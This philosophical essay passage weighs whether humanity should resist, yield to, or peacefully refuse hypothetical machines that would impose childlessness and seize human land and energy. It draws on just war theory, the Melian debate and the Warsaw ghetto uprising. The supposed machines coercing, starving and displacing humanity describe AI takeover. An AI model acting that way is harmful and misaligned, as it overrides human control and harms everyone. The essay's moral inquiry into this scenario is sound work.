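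The Melians, often cited to show that the weak should yield, could have saved their families and their city by yielding to Athens, whereas yielding to the machines would save only the people already alive. If life under Athens was worth 60 to the Melians, freedom 100 and defeat −20, resisting was the better choice only if its chance of success was above 67%. If a graceful ending is worth only 10 and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to 25%. The Athenian offer was also easier to believe, because Athens needed living Melians to pay tribute every year. Machines that wanted humanity's land and energy would have no such reason to look after people.

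Some Melians survived in slavery. When Sparta defeated Athens about a decade later, the Spartan commander Lysander brought the survivors home. A people that has died out peacefully can't recover this way.

In the Melian debate, the island's leaders also didn't let the envoys address the ordinary citizens, so a few men chose war for everyone, including the women and children who were later enslaved.

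### Whether hopeless resistance can be right

Many philosophers of war hold that a country may fight only if it has a reasonable prospect of success. Lang takes "reasonable" to mean that the chance must not be very low. This condition isn't part of international law, since the United Nations Charter lets a state defend itself against armed attack whatever its chances. It can also seem perverse, because the stronger the aggressor, the harder it is to justify resisting.

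Lang defends the condition by pointing to the people who would fight and die. A man who hits back at a much stronger attacker risks mainly himself, and onlookers may admire his courage. A government that fights orders soldiers to risk their lives and exposes civilians who may have wanted peace. It shouldn't waste their lives when fighting has almost no chance of gaining them anything.

The odds of victory matter, but no single threshold is reasonable in every war. A 20% chance might not justify the deaths if an invader wants only to change the flag, but a 1% chance might if the invader will kill everyone anyway. Lang similarly says that leaders shouldn't make decisions that will predictably lead to mass slaughter unless they think their people face enslavement or mass killing in any case.

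Lang also argues that a country may kill to stop a "bloodless invasion", in which the invader will hurt nobody who submits. Lang compares the invader to a mugger who demands £50 and threatens to kill you if you refuse. You may not kill him merely to save £50, but you may push him away. If you do, he will try to kill you, and then you may kill him to save your life. Since you already know he will do this, Lang concludes that you may use lethal force at once. Critics reply that you could have saved a life by handing over the money. Lang answers that the mugger's willingness to kill shouldn't take away your right to push him.

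An order to have no more children would take much more from people than robbery or the loss of national independence. It would take away their control over their bodies and families, and it would end every human community. The 1948 Genocide Convention counts "measures intended to prevent births within the group" as genocide when the aim is to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. If a human government imposed such an order on a people to wipe them out, few would say that they had to submit because the government had not fired a shot. Humanity would have at least as strong a justification for resisting the machines, though this would not improve its chances of success.

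### Fighting for honour

The philosopher Daniel Statman noticed that the success condition seems to condemn some of the people we most admire. In April 1943, several hundred Jewish fighters in the Warsaw ghetto took up arms against the Germans who had come to deport its remaining inhabitants to the Treblinka death camp and other camps. The fighters knew they would almost certainly die. One of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". If people may kill in self-defence only when they have a reasonable chance of saving themselves, the fighters had no right to kill the Germans, which is very hard to believe.

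According to *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022), Statman's solution is that victims can defend their honour even when they can't defend their lives. An attacker treats them as objects to use or throw away. By resisting, they show him, themselves and anyone watching that they are not objects, and they succeed in this even if they die. On this view, humanity could be right to fight a war it was sure to lose.

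Hereth objects that this solution faces a dilemma. If people who don't fight lose their honour, then so did Holocaust victims who went to their deaths without fighting, and so do rape victims who don't struggle, which Hereth finds repugnant. But if people keep their honour without fighting, they don't need to hurt anyone to protect it, so Statman has not justified the violence. In *Necessity and Liability*, Joseph Bowen similarly asks why someone should express their worth by harming an attacker if a harmless act would express it equally well.

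The objection works against the claim that honour requires violence, but it less clearly shows that the Warsaw uprising was wrong, because the fighters had other reasons to fight. Surrender led to Treblinka, so *G* was hardly better than *F*, and even a tiny chance that a few people would escape could justify resisting. Humanity would be in the same position if it knew that the machines meant to kill everyone whatever people did. If the machines' offer of a gentle ending were sincere, people would give up much more by fighting for honour.

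Resistance might also harm people who didn't choose it. Husak (2018) rules this out in his case of futile self-defence, where an angered attacker may cause the victim more pain but won't hurt anyone else. But in a war with machines, one group's attack on a data centre might lead the machines to cut off food to whole cities. Suppose Ann thinks a gentle ending is worth 10 and Ben thinks it is worth 60. Both trust the machines' promise, give resistance a 40% chance of success, and expect defeat after resisting to be worth −20. Ann needs a 25% chance of success to justify fighting, so she would fight. Ben needs 67%, so he would yield. If Ann attacks and the machines retaliate against everyone, Ben loses the peaceful life he would have chosen.

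Most of the blame would fall on the machines, or on the people who built them, but Ann would have known what was likely to happen to Ben. An appeal to honour doesn't help her much, since she could risk her own life for her honour without risking his. Ideas of honour also differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Just War Theory* gives the example of a suicidal defence, which some cultures consider honourable. Ben might see more honour in caring for his parents until they die.

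Yielding can harm others too. If Ben's side surrendered on everyone's behalf and helped the machines enforce childlessness, Ann would lose the family she wanted. Lang suggests that the right to resist may depend partly on public support, provided that the public knows the true odds. That rule is sensible for a country with a government. Humanity has no government, but the rule would at least count against a small group that started a war or surrendered in everyone's name.

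### Refusing without violence

Saying that humanity should "accept" its ending could mean that people should agree to it, or only that they shouldn't fight. People can refuse to agree without harming anyone. They might obey the machines under protest, or openly disobey them by having children, keeping their farms and refusing to help.

The objections to Statman count in favour of such a refusal. People can show that they are not objects by saying no, which doesn't require anyone to die. Hereth quotes the philosopher Carol Hay, who thinks that sometimes an oppressed person can only recognise that something is wrong with her situation, and that this is still better than nothing. Hereth tentatively concludes that some forms of harmless resistance are always enough to keep one's honour. Statman is less sure about nonviolence. He thinks Gandhi escaped humiliation because he had stopped caring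 about honour, not because nonviolence restored it. But even on Statman's interpretation, Gandhi kept his self-respect without hurting anyone.

Refusing to agree can matter even if it doesn't change what the machines do. Agreeing under threat would leave a false record that humanity gave up its place willingly, and it would give the machines' owners an excuse.

Open disobedience carries more risk. Machines might cut off food to families with children, so some of the harm would again fall on people who never chose to resist. Parents would have to consider what kind of life their children could expect. But peaceful refusal would probably anger the machines less than a war. If peaceful refusal lowered the value of defeat only to −5, and the machines had an even chance of keeping their promise to people who yielded, the threshold would be 10/105, or about 10%, compared with 21% for armed resistance.

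Nonviolence may also be more likely to succeed than violence, at least against human rulers. In a 2011 book, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or foreign occupiers. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people, including some of the officials and soldiers the rulers relied on. When enough of these people stopped cooperating, the rulers couldn't keep ruling.

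Machines that ran every farm and power station without human help could ignore a general strike. Peaceful refusal is therefore likely to work best before they reach that point, while engineers can still decline to build more powerful machines, technicians to connect them to power, and voters to put them in charge.
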